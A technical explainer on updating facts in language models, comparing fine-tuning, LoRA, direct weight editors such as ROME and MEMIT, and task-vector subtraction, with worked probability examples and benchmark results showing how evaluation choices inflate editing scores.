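# Updating Facts in Language Models by Fine-Tuning and Weight Arithmetic

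## What does it mean to update a fact in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. It also learns facts from that writing. For example, given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a trained model continues with "Seattle". Because the training text ends at some date, some of the model's answers become outdated as the world changes. The model also keeps any errors it learned from the text. Knowledge editing means changing chosen facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method is a short round of further training on the corrected answers. Other methods calculate a change to the model's internal numbers directly, or add and subtract changes that earlier training produced.

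Keir Starmer was the British prime minister throughout 2025, and Andy Burnham succeeded him on 20 July 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). A model whose training text ends in 2025 will answer "Keir Starmer" when a user asks who the prime minister is. That answer is the old fact, and "Andy Burnham" is the new fact that should replace it. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explained the problem with the same question, using Theresa May as the old fact and Boris Johnson as the new one.

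### How weights hold facts

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Researchers write them all together as θ. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a new vector (a list of numbers) for every token. In a transformer, the standard design, a layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, often called an MLP, processes each token separately.

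Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They ran the model on 1,000 factual statements under three conditions. The first was a normal run. In the second, they added noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the normal run. Restoring the vector in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention output recovered 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in an encoding of the subject and output an encoding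 of its properties, which attention in later layers then carries to the end of the sentence.

On this account, a weight matrix $W$ works as a memory that pairs keys with values, $Wk \approx v$, where the key $k$ represents the Space Needle and the value $v$ encodes what the model has learned about it. Unlike a database, which stores each entry separately, the matrix uses the same numbers for every key. Adding $u k_*^{\top}$ to $W$ to change the output for one key $k_*$ therefore also changes the output for any other key $k$ by $u\,(k_*^{\top}k)$, which is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular. Meng and colleagues easily produced such spillover when they used two earlier editing methods to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and GPT-2 XL began to describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist.

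Theory suggests how densely a model can store facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) treats a set of facts as a function from keys to values and shows that, at a fixed number of bits per weight, any model needs at least on the order of $|K|\log|V|$ weights for $|K|$ keys and $|V|$ possible values. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a construction that reaches this kind of limit, storing $F$ facts in on the order of $F\log F$ feed-forward weights. A store this dense has no weights reserved for a single fact.

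Researchers disagree somewhat about where a model stores facts. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes knowledge as spread non-locally over many weights, and the editor trained in that paper made its largest changes in attention. This conflicts less than it seems to with Meng and colleagues' finding about middle layers, since even a single middle layer contains millions of weights. Both findings rule out one record per fact, as does Meng and colleagues' further observation that a model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle", so that changing both takes two edits.

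### Fine-tuning, LoRA and direct editing

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on example questions with the desired answers. For a question $x$ and desired answer $y$, the training program computes the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is large when the model gives $y$ a low probability. It then works out how the loss depends on each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

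$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After enough steps on "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer "Andy Burnham", the model gives that answer. The loss contains no instruction to leave other answers alone.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition to it, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $m or n$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained weights for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that training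 usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$, so the update requires no extra computation when the model runs.

Fine-tuning is usually compared with two methods that calculate the weight change directly, ROME and MEMIT. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues' study of GPT-2 XL, computes a key that represents the subject and a value that makes the model produce the new answer. It then edits one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer so that it maps the key to the value, while changing other stored pairs as little as possible. ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) develops ROME into MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

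### New, familiar and contradictory facts

How hard it is to update a fact depends on what the model has already learned. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi et al., 2025) sorts incoming facts into novel, familiar and dissonant. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" is familiar to a model that already completes the sentence that way, and training on it again adds nothing. The paper's novel facts, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", were invented by another model so that no model could have seen them before. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" is dissonant because it contradicts the answer the model already gives, and training on it is a contradictory update.

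Which label applies to a statement depends on the model. "Andy Burnham is prime minister" contradicts what a model from 2025 learned, but is familiar to one trained on the news of August 2026. Clemente and colleagues found that simple classifiers could tell the three kinds of statement apart with high accuracy from a model's gradients and activations (the vectors it computes as it processes a statement). A developer could therefore, in principle, check which kind a statement is before training the model on it.

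De Cao and colleagues name two sources of contradictions: the model learned something false, or something true went out of date. Their example of the first is a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia instead of Windhoek. Nobody needs the old answer in that case. When the world has changed, the old answer is still correct about the past, so a good update would keep "Keir Starmer" for questions about 2025. Clemente and colleagues point out that people did this with Pluto, learning that it no longer counts as a planet while still remembering that it once did. The standard definition of the task doesn't distinguish between correcting a false answer and updating an outdated one.

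### The task and its three measures

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, the paper that proposed F-Learning (making the model forget the old fact before teaching it the new one), state the task in the form that most of the field uses. Let $f_\theta$ be the model before the update and $f_{\theta^*}$ the model after it. For a question $x_i$ with new answer $y_i^{new}$, let $N(x_i)$ be the question together with all its rewordings. The updated model should satisfy

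$$f_{\theta^*}(x) = \begin{cases} y_i^{new} & \text{if } x \in N(x_i),\\ f_\theta(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Three measures follow from this. Reliability is how often the updated model gives the new answer to the trained question. Generality is how often it gives that answer to rewordings of the question, such as "Who is the UK PM?". Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Some papers call generality "generalisation" and locality "specificity". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still lists the three measures as the traditional evaluation.

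Locality is the least settled of the three. Ni and colleagues count unchanged answers. Mitchell and colleagues compare the full probability distributions before and after the update, which also detects shifts too small to change the answer. Under both measures, locality differs from accuracy, because a model that was wrong about an unrelated matter must stay wrong to score well. De Cao and colleagues defend this because a company may have tested a model's existing answers extensively and will not want them to change.

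The second line of the definition is also too strict. "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" is not a rewording of the question about the prime minister, so the definition, read literally, requires the updated model to keep giving the old answer.

### Two test sets built on false facts

Most of the experiments use one of two datasets. The first, zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), is a set of questions with rewordings. Ni and colleagues print one entry in full, about the software engineer Watts Humphrey. The question is "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", the old fact is "Trinity College" and the new fact is "University of Michigan". A reworded question tests generality, and an unrelated one, about the cast of the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, tests locality.

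The new answer in the Humphrey entry, the University of Michigan, is deliberately false. Ni and colleagues want new facts to be false so that the model can only have learned them from the update. If they were true, the model might have learned them in its original training. Ni and colleagues also say that the old facts are true, but Humphrey's old answer is "Trinity College", while the entry's field for the correct answer reads "Illinois Institute of Technology". De Cao and colleagues prepared the data by training a smaller model, BART, on the questions and using its lower-ranked guesses as the new answers. "Trinity College" is probably also one of BART's guesses, because it appears in a field for the model's prediction. Ni and colleagues first trained their models on the old answers for three passes through the data, to ensure that there was something to overwrite. The MEMIT experiments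 on zsRE insert the true answers instead of the false ones, so scores reported under the same dataset name can refer to different tasks.

A replacement that a model already ranks among its top guesses may also be easy to teach. Partly for that reason, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with a false statement that starts out much less probable than the true one, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The records also include rewordings and questions about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still right. Locality tests can detect much more damage when they use these neighbours. After plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL on single facts, accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the share of CounterFact's neighbouring questions where the model preferred the right answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

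CounterFact's original scoring is also generous because it counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even when the model would output something else.

### How scoring can flatter a method

An answer such as "University of Michigan" takes several tokens, and a model writes them one at a time, each depending on those before it. Many papers on editing score the answer by teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens at each position and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. A model that would have begun with "Trinity" is still given "University of" and may then predict "Michigan". The usual score is also the share of tokens that match, so "University of Chicago" would get partial credit.

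Partial credit of this sort may explain why Ni and colleagues' LLaMA2-7B model, trained on the old zsRE answers and not yet updated, already scored 43.70% on the new answers, which it supposedly had not learned. On CounterFact, the starting score was 18.47%. Any gain in reliability from an update has to be compared with these starting scores.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the scoring method affects the results. They tested six editing methods on three models, changing one fact at a time. They first used the customary scoring, then tested the models like ordinary question-answering systems, where the model writes its own answer and stops by itself, and a second model judges the answer. Average reliability fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, their own set of real questions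 with true answers.

They then changed the scoring one step at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. The table gives reliability when the prompt includes ordinary task instructions, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning (FT-M) | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preceding tokens supplied, output cut to the answer's length, credit per token | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
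| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Second model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Supplying the correct tokens inflates scores by 8 to 14 points here, and cutting the output to the length of the correct answer inflates them by 17 to 23. When the prompt is the bare question, supplying the tokens makes a difference of less than four points for these three methods, but fine-tuning drops from 100% to 20.2% once the model has to stop by itself. Edited models tend to continue after the right answer, repeating or contradicting it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Evaluations with one of these flaws usually have both, since supplying the correct tokens also sets the length of the output.

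Two methods that store edits in added components, WISE and GRACE, pull down Yang and colleagues' headline figure, an average of 38.5% for one model on QAEdit. WISE scored only 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%, while fine-tuning scored 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and MEND, the editing method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, 33.3%. Under the more generous customary scoring, WISE and GRACE both ranked above ROME and MEMIT, so that scoring distorts the ranking of methods as well as inflating their scores.

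## How does fine-tuning overwrite an old fact, and why is the overwriting often partial?

A training example for a new fact contains the question and the new answer. The old answer appears nowhere in it, but it loses probability anyway, because of how a language model turns scores into probabilities. For every token $v$ that could come next, the model computes a score $z_v$, and the probability of that token is

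$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so one answer can only gain what others lose. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, a paper on fine-tuning as an editing method, work out how the fine-tuning loss for the new answer $a$, known as cross-entropy, acts on each score. A training step of size $\eta$, taken directly on the scores, gives

$$z_a \leftarrow z_a + \eta\,(1-p_a), \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v - \eta\,p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq a.$$

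Suppose that a model gives "Keir Starmer" a probability of 0.90, "Andy Burnham" 0.02 and some third name 0.08, and treat each name as a single token. With a step size of 1, Burnham's score rises by 0.98, Starmer's falls by 0.90 and the third name's falls by 0.08. Repeating the step gives these probabilities:

| Steps taken | Old answer (Starmer) | New answer (Burnham) | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
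| 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning lowers the score of the old answer, Starmer, the most because it holds most of the probability. The third name's score also falls at every step, but its probability rises at first because Starmer's score falls faster. Starmer starts out 11 times as likely as the third name and ends up only twice as likely. Jeong and colleagues object to this side effect of cross-entropy, which does nothing to preserve the relative probabilities of the answers that nobody meant to edit.

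Training on the new answer already suppresses the old one, with the largest effect at the start, when the old answer is strongest. F-Learning's separate forgetting step therefore looks redundant for the trained wording. If it adds anything, it must change something that ordinary training doesn't, such as the old answer to a differently worded question.

### Why other wordings can keep the old answer

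Real training changes the scores indirectly, by changing weights. Suppose we train only the model's last matrix, $W$, which turns a vector $h$ for the question into scores, $z = Wh$. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities and $e_a$ a list with 1 at the new answer and 0 everywhere else. One training step adds $-\eta\,(p - e_a)\,h^{\top}$ to $W$. Like an edit to a feed-forward matrix, this also affects other questions. The scores for a question with vector $h'$ change by $-\eta\,(p - e_a)$ multiplied by the overlap $h^{\top}h'$. If $h$ has length 1, the scores for the trained question change exactly as in the table, and a rewording with an overlap of 0.3 gets 30% of each change. If the rewording also started at 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, it would still give Starmer 0.81 and Burnham 0.07 after the three steps, when Burnham is already more likely than Starmer for the trained wording.

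When training changes all the layers, the same idea holds in a more general form, which Ren and Sutherland proposed in 2024 and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates. For the first token of the answer, training on question $x$ changes the log-probabilities for another question $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

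$\mathcal{G}$ is the push on the scores at the trained question, which was $p - e_a$ in the simple case. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the two questions depend on the weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in score into changes in log-probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis built on this formula, found that $\mathcal{K}$ stays fairly stable during training on a small image-recognition task. If that carries over to language models, longer training on one wording does little to increase $\mathcal{K}$ between it and the other wordings.

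Training for longer also has less and less effect. The downward pushes on all the other answers add up to $1-p_a$, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the new answer under the trained wording. Training then stops changing the model, even if other wordings still produce the old answer.

A test in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) fits this account. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as who someone's mother is. With one wording per relation, accuracy on test wordings was 42% after four passes through the data, 55% after six and 52% after ten. With ten wordings and a single pass, it was 91%. The model saw each fact ten times in both the ten-pass run and the single-pass run, although the ten wordings took about twice as much text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts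 Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found that varied examples make new facts easier to use. Because Wu and colleagues' facts were invented, the model had no old answers to overwrite, but the result does show that training on one wording carries over poorly to others.

The evidence on formats is less direct. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts it already knew and another on facts it didn't. On questions like those in training, the first copy scored 40.3% and the second 28.3%. The 12-point gap shrank to 9 points on other questions from the same collection, to 4 on questions from a second collection, and to 1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU differs from the training questions in both subject and format, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results do suggest that the effect of fine-tuning weakens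 as questions become less like those in training.

The largest gaps appear between languages. After fine-tuning on invented facts in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of questions about them correctly in English and 19% in Zulu, according to *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025). *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) traces such failures, in a controlled setting, to models that form separate representations of the same fact in different languages. An English update can then leave the other representations unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that facts learned through English questions carried over to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese questions when people and places kept the same names, but not when the names changed with the language. A different name gives the model a different starting vector, so the new question overlaps less with the trained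 one.

An update can also miss for reasons other than low overlap. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) studied direct weight editors such as ROME and MEMIT and found two separate causes of failure. Sometimes the edit barely moves the model's representation in the second language. Other times it moves the representation, but in a different direction than an edit made in that language would. The second problem persisted across languages and layers. The paper leaves open whether fine-tuning has the same trouble, but $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix, so in principle it can change the direction of a push as well as weaken it.

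This makes it hard to update a fact in all its wordings without also changing neighbouring facts. The new answer reaches a reworded question only if that question overlaps heavily with the trained one, but questions about neighbouring facts must overlap little with it to keep their own answers. The overlap that would carry "Andy Burnham" over to "Who is the UK PM?" may also carry it to a question about the prime minister of Australia.

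### What happens to facts the model already knew

Wu and colleagues also tested overwriting directly. They took 400 real facts for each of five relations (mother, capital, author, place of education, and what kind of thing something is) and replaced each answer with a wrong one, such as Paris for Germany's capital. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the false versions in two phases. The model first memorised each pair of names joined by a meaningless symbol, then trained on ordinary questions that gave the symbol its meaning. Afterwards, they asked about every fact in ten wordings and checked for both the original and the false answer.

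Before training, the model could answer 30% of the facts correctly across the test wordings. Wu and colleagues counted these as known and the others as unknown. Afterwards, the known facts divided as follows:

| Answers given after training | Share of known facts |
|---|---|
| Only the new (false) answer | 29.1% |
| Both the new and the original answer | 37.2% |
| Only the original answer | 12.2% |
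| Neither | 21.4% |

Training therefore replaced the old answer cleanly for fewer than a third of the known facts, and the original answer still appeared for about half of them. Training often failed to remove the old answer, as one would expect if it stops once the model reliably gives the new answer to the wordings used in training. Learning the new answer was not the main obstacle, since it appeared for 66% of the known facts, compared with 56% of the unknown ones, for which the model had no reliable old answer to replace.

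The evidence is limited to a single small model, and its two-phase training differs from the plain fine-tuning that most editing papers use. Wu and colleagues also usually check whether the answer appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens, so some of the "both" cases may be single replies that contained both names. After training on false answers, the model gave correct answers for 7.1% of the unknown facts. Most likely, it already knew them in part and answered some wordings correctly from the start, which would make the division between known and unknown facts less clear.

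Larger models trained on one update at a time show the old answer less often. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) updated Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and counted how often reworded questions still produced the outdated answer. The rate was 9.8% on CounterFact and 6.8% on zsRE after LoRA fine-tuning, and 8.6% and 8.3% after MEMIT. These figures count replies, whereas Wu and colleagues counted a fact as surviving if any of ten wordings brought the old answer back. That condition is much easier to meet, so the two results are closer than 10% and 50% suggest. A model that rarely gives the old answer may still be inconsistent. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) found that overwritten models often give the new fact and then contradict it within the same reply.

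### Is plain fine-tuning a poor editor, or was it badly tested?

Papers on ROME, MEMIT and their successors have used fine-tuning as a weak baseline. The usual criticism is that it overfits the new facts and damages the model's other knowledge. Since 2024, several groups have argued that fine-tuning performed poorly because of how people ran it.

In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) kept the standard training method and changed the data. They applied the loss only to the answer, not the question. For each of 10,000 edits, they added 15 variants of the question, made by putting random generated text in front of it, and 20 unrelated facts that should stay the same. They then used LoRA to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on the resulting 360,000 sentences.

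On CounterFact, naive fine-tuning scored 52.8 on the harmonic mean of reliability, generality and locality. Restricting the loss to the answer raised the score to 54.3. Adding the question variants raised it to 63.7, and adding the unrelated facts raised it to 86.5, just above MEMIT's 85.8. The unrelated facts mainly improved locality, which rose from 38.0% to 72.0%. Training only layers 3 to 5, without LoRA, raised the overall score to 91.1. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, however, ROME scored higher on CounterFact than fine-tuning, at 89.2 compared with 83.1.

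To see whether a separate forgetting step might help, it is useful to look at a side experiment in which they added a second loss, DPO, which explicitly rewards the model for preferring the new answer to the old one. The score fell from 86.5 to 85.5. The gradient account predicts roughly this result, since cross-entropy already pushes the old answer down. The experiment doesn't test F-Learning, though, because DPO still works through the model's output on particular wordings.

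The training that produced these gains also lowered a measure of fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, from 622 to 352. Mixing ordinary Wikipedia text into the training brought fluency back to 609 and lowered the editing score by less than two points. Gangadhar and Stratos did not measure general abilities such as arithmetic or translation.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame the order of training. Researchers who study editing usually train a model on one fact until it has memorised it, then move to the next and never return. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole set several times. In depth-first training, each new fact can overwrite the ones before it. Yang and colleagues showed this with 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, divided into five groups of 200.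 After depth-first training on all five groups, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After five breadth-first passes, it gave the new answer for at least 97% of every group.

Changing only the order raised the reliability of FT-M, the fine-tuning baseline that trains on the whole answer, from 75.3% to 99.7% on zsRE with Llama-3-8B, and from 41.1% to 100% with Mistral-7B. Another common baseline, FT-L, stayed near zero in either order. It trains on only the last token of the answer, so papers that used it to represent fine-tuning were testing a method that had little chance of working.

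Changing the training order did not fix the damage to general abilities, which Yang and colleagues measure as an average over five tasks including maths, translation and general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from averaging the gradient over many facts before each step, instead of taking a step after every fact. They then tried training at 160 locations in Llama-3-8B, one at a time. Nearly all of them gave near-perfect reliability. Training early layers, around 3 to 8, gave the highest generality, while training later layers best preserved general abilities, particularly when it changed only one of the matrices in the feed-forward network. Yang and colleagues prioritised general abilities and chose layer 22 of 32. They left training all the weights out of the comparison because it performed so badly.

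The resulting recipe, LocFT-BF, reached 99.0% reliability after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 66.7% for the best rival, RLEdit, and 26.2% for MEMIT. The model had to write its own answers, so the inflated scoring common in this field doesn't explain the result. After 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, reliability was 99.8% and generality was 57.6%, while the model's general-ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

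Yang and colleagues measured general abilities instead of locality, arguing that this tests for damage more rigorously. The weakness of this choice is that a model can still do arithmetic while getting facts close to the edited ones wrong. In 2026, Jeong and colleagues reran LocFT-BF from its official code, with the same layer and the same number of edits, and measured both locality and general abilities.

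| Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits with LocFT-BF | zsRE, Yang and colleagues | zsRE, Jeong and colleagues | CounterFact, Yang and colleagues | CounterFact, Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Generality | 75.8% | 89.2% | 33.2% | 55.8% |
| Locality | not measured | 51.2% | not measured | 1.9% |
| General abilities, before → after | 57.3 → 57.0 | 62.1 → 62.1 | 57.3 → 57.1 | 62.1 → 41.9 |

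In the rerun, breadth-first fine-tuning again taught the new answers, but on CounterFact it also changed almost all the answers that should have stayed the same. Three runs with different random seeds agreed. General abilities fell by a third there, which contradicts the original paper. Rival methods also changed most of the answers that should have stayed the same on this test. AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT, kept 15.8% of them, and ROME kept 1.0%. Jeong and colleagues used the more generous scoring for generality, which explains some but not all of the difference in that row, since LocFT-BF still reached 53% on 500 CounterFact cases when the model wrote its own answers.

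Their method, KLOD, still uses fine-tuning but changes the loss. It stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85, and it penalises changes to the balance among all the other answers and to the model's predictions within the question itself. Locality rose from 1.9% to 44.8% on CounterFact and from 51.2% to 86.5% on zsRE, while reliability stayed above 99%. Stopping at 0.85 by itself only brought CounterFact locality to 2.0%, but adding the penalty on the balance among other answers brought it to 41.3%. So the reshuffling in the small worked example, where the third name's probability rose relative to Starmer's, seems to account for much of the harm that people attributed to fine-tuning itself. Generality on CounterFact fell from 55.8% to 47.4%, which is the same trade-off between carrying the edit over to rewordings and leaving neighbouring facts unchanged.

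The best remaining argument for the specialised editors is how well their edits carry over to reworded questions. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Edits made with an adapted version of MEMIT carried over substantially better than those made with constrained fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also generalised poorly in Yang and colleagues' CounterFact test, scoring 33.2%, because that dataset's "rewording" is the original prompt with irrelevant text in front of it. They report that training on such prompts closes the gap with MEMIT, as it had for Gangadhar and Stratos, but a developer who fine-tunes on a single wording has no reason to expect the same result.

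The search over 160 locations also does not fully settle which layer to train. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tested training a single layer, using six different layers and three learning rates. On all three of its datasets, the best combination did worse than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. The goal there was to teach a model specialised material, though, and a narrow change may be better suited to replacing individual answers.

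A remaining objection is that facts don't arrive in one batch. Several papers from November 2026 still train their fine-tuning baselines one edit at a time. *MuEdit* (2026) gives each edit 30 passes, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) trains a new LoRA module for every edit and merges it into the model before starting the next. Yang and colleagues answer that a developer can keep all the edits so far and retrain on the full list whenever a new one comes in, or after a few have accumulated. At their reported 0.27 seconds per edit, 3,000 zsRE edits take about 14 minutes. But the developer must still have the earlier edits. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact facts one at a time, without retraining on earlier ones, reliability fell from 99.95% after 1,000 edits to 0.67% after 3,000.

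## How can subtracting weights make a model forget?

Fine-tuning on a new answer lowers the old answer's probability mainly for the trained wording. Subtraction targets the old answer directly. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the old fact, so that the copy gives the old answer with even more confidence. The task vector is the copy's weights minus the original's:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta.$$

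Adding $\tau$ to the original model would reproduce the copy. Negation moves the original the other way,

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\tau,$$

where $\lambda$, the forgetting rate, sets how far. The subtraction itself involves no further training.

Researchers introduced this technique in December 2022 as task arithmetic and applied it to whole tasks rather than single facts. In one experiment, they tried to make CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, worse at recognising the contents of eight image collections, such as photographs of cars. Subtraction lowered average accuracy on the eight collections from 48.1% to 24.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 63.3% to 60.9%, according to figures listed in *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025).

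### Why subtraction raises the loss

Suppose that fine-tuning on the old fact takes one small step of size $\eta$. Let $L$ be the loss on the old fact and $g$ its gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The step gives $\tau = -\eta g$, so subtracting $\lambda\tau$ adds $\lambda\eta g$ to the weights. For a small change, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta - \lambda\tau) \approx L(\theta) + \lambda\eta\,(g \cdot g) = L(\theta) + \lambda\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

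A squared length is never negative, so the loss on the old fact rises and the old answer becomes less likely. The same change affects any other fact $j$, with loss $L_j$ and gradient $g_j$:

$$L_j(\theta - \lambda\tau) \approx L_j(\theta) + \lambda\eta\,(g \cdot g_j).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, subtraction also damages fact $j$. If they are perpendicular, fact $j$ is unchanged, and if they point in opposing directions, the model assigns it a higher probability. As in fine-tuning, the effect is larger when the gradients overlap more, so forgetting "Keir Starmer" should also weaken that answer to rewordings of the question about the prime minister, along with any neighbouring fact that overlaps as much as the rewordings do.

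For one small step, negation is the same as gradient ascent, which trains a model in the direction that raises its loss, but the two differ over longer training. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that the loss in gradient ascent generally has no upper limit, which makes the updates hard to control and often ruins the model. Negation instead uses a task vector from ordinary training, which slows down as the loss falls. The developer can try several values of $\lambda$ on the same vector and keep the best, although a large enough $\lambda$ will also ruin the model.

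Raising the loss on the old answer does not select the new one. In the earlier example, the model gives Starmer a probability of 0.90, Burnham 0.02 and a third name 0.08. One training step of size 1 on the old answer, taken directly on the scores, raises Starmer's score by 0.10 and lowers Burnham's by 0.02 and the third name's by 0.08. Subtracting ten times that change leaves Starmer at 0.62, Burnham at 0.05 and the third name at 0.33. Most of the probability Starmer loses goes to the third name because it was the runner-up, so the model still has to be trained on the new fact, as in the second step of F-Learning.

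### When the model already fits the old fact

A model with a single weight shows a difficulty with this method. Let its loss on the old fact be $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 3$. Suppose training moves the weight from 0 to 2, so the task vector is 2. Subtracting half of it from the starting weight gives −1 and raises the loss from 4.5 to 8. The small-step formula predicts 7.5, which is slightly too low because the loss curve gets steeper further from 3.

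If the weight instead starts at $\theta = 2.9$, the model already fits the old fact well. Even if training moves the weight all the way to 3, the task vector is only 0.1. Subtracting half of it from the starting weight gives 2.85 and raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.011. To bring the weight down to −1, as before, $\lambda$ would have to be 39.

A contradictory update starts from this second position because the model already gives the old answer. The loss on that answer is usually low, so more training on it produces a short vector. Ni and colleagues strengthened this effect by training their models on the old answers for three passes before any update. A large $\lambda$ can compensate for a short vector, but it also multiplies everything else in the vector, including incidental effects such as those from the order of the training examples.

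Real training differs from the toy example because cross-entropy loss never reaches a minimum where training would stop. Suppose a single weight sets the old answer's probability as $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with loss $-\log p$. At $\theta = 4$ the probability is 98%. One training step of size 1 adds only 0.018 to the weight, so subtracting that step to bring the probability down to 50% would take a $\lambda$ of about 220. After 100 steps, the weight has risen by about 1, and a $\lambda$ of about 4 is enough. Longer training on a known fact therefore keeps lengthening the vector, but more and more slowly. Adam, the optimiser that most fine-tuning uses, also rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients can still produce sizeable changes. A developer can't tell from a vector's length how much of it concerns the fact.

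### What else the vector contains

A training example can teach a format as well as a fact. Training a model to answer "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Keir Starmer" also trains it to reply with a bare name and stop. When a vector covers many facts, this shared lesson can outweigh them. Suppose the gradients for 1,000 facts each contain a part of length 1 that is identical for all, and a part of length 10 that is specific to the fact and perpendicular to all the others. The shared parts add up to a length of 1,000, but the specific parts add up to only $10\sqrt{1000}$, or about 316, so the sum mostly reflects the format even though each gradient mostly reflects its fact. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because a model soon learns the format and those gradients then fade. But if the model used to answer in long paragraphs, its vector would still include the change to short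 answers.

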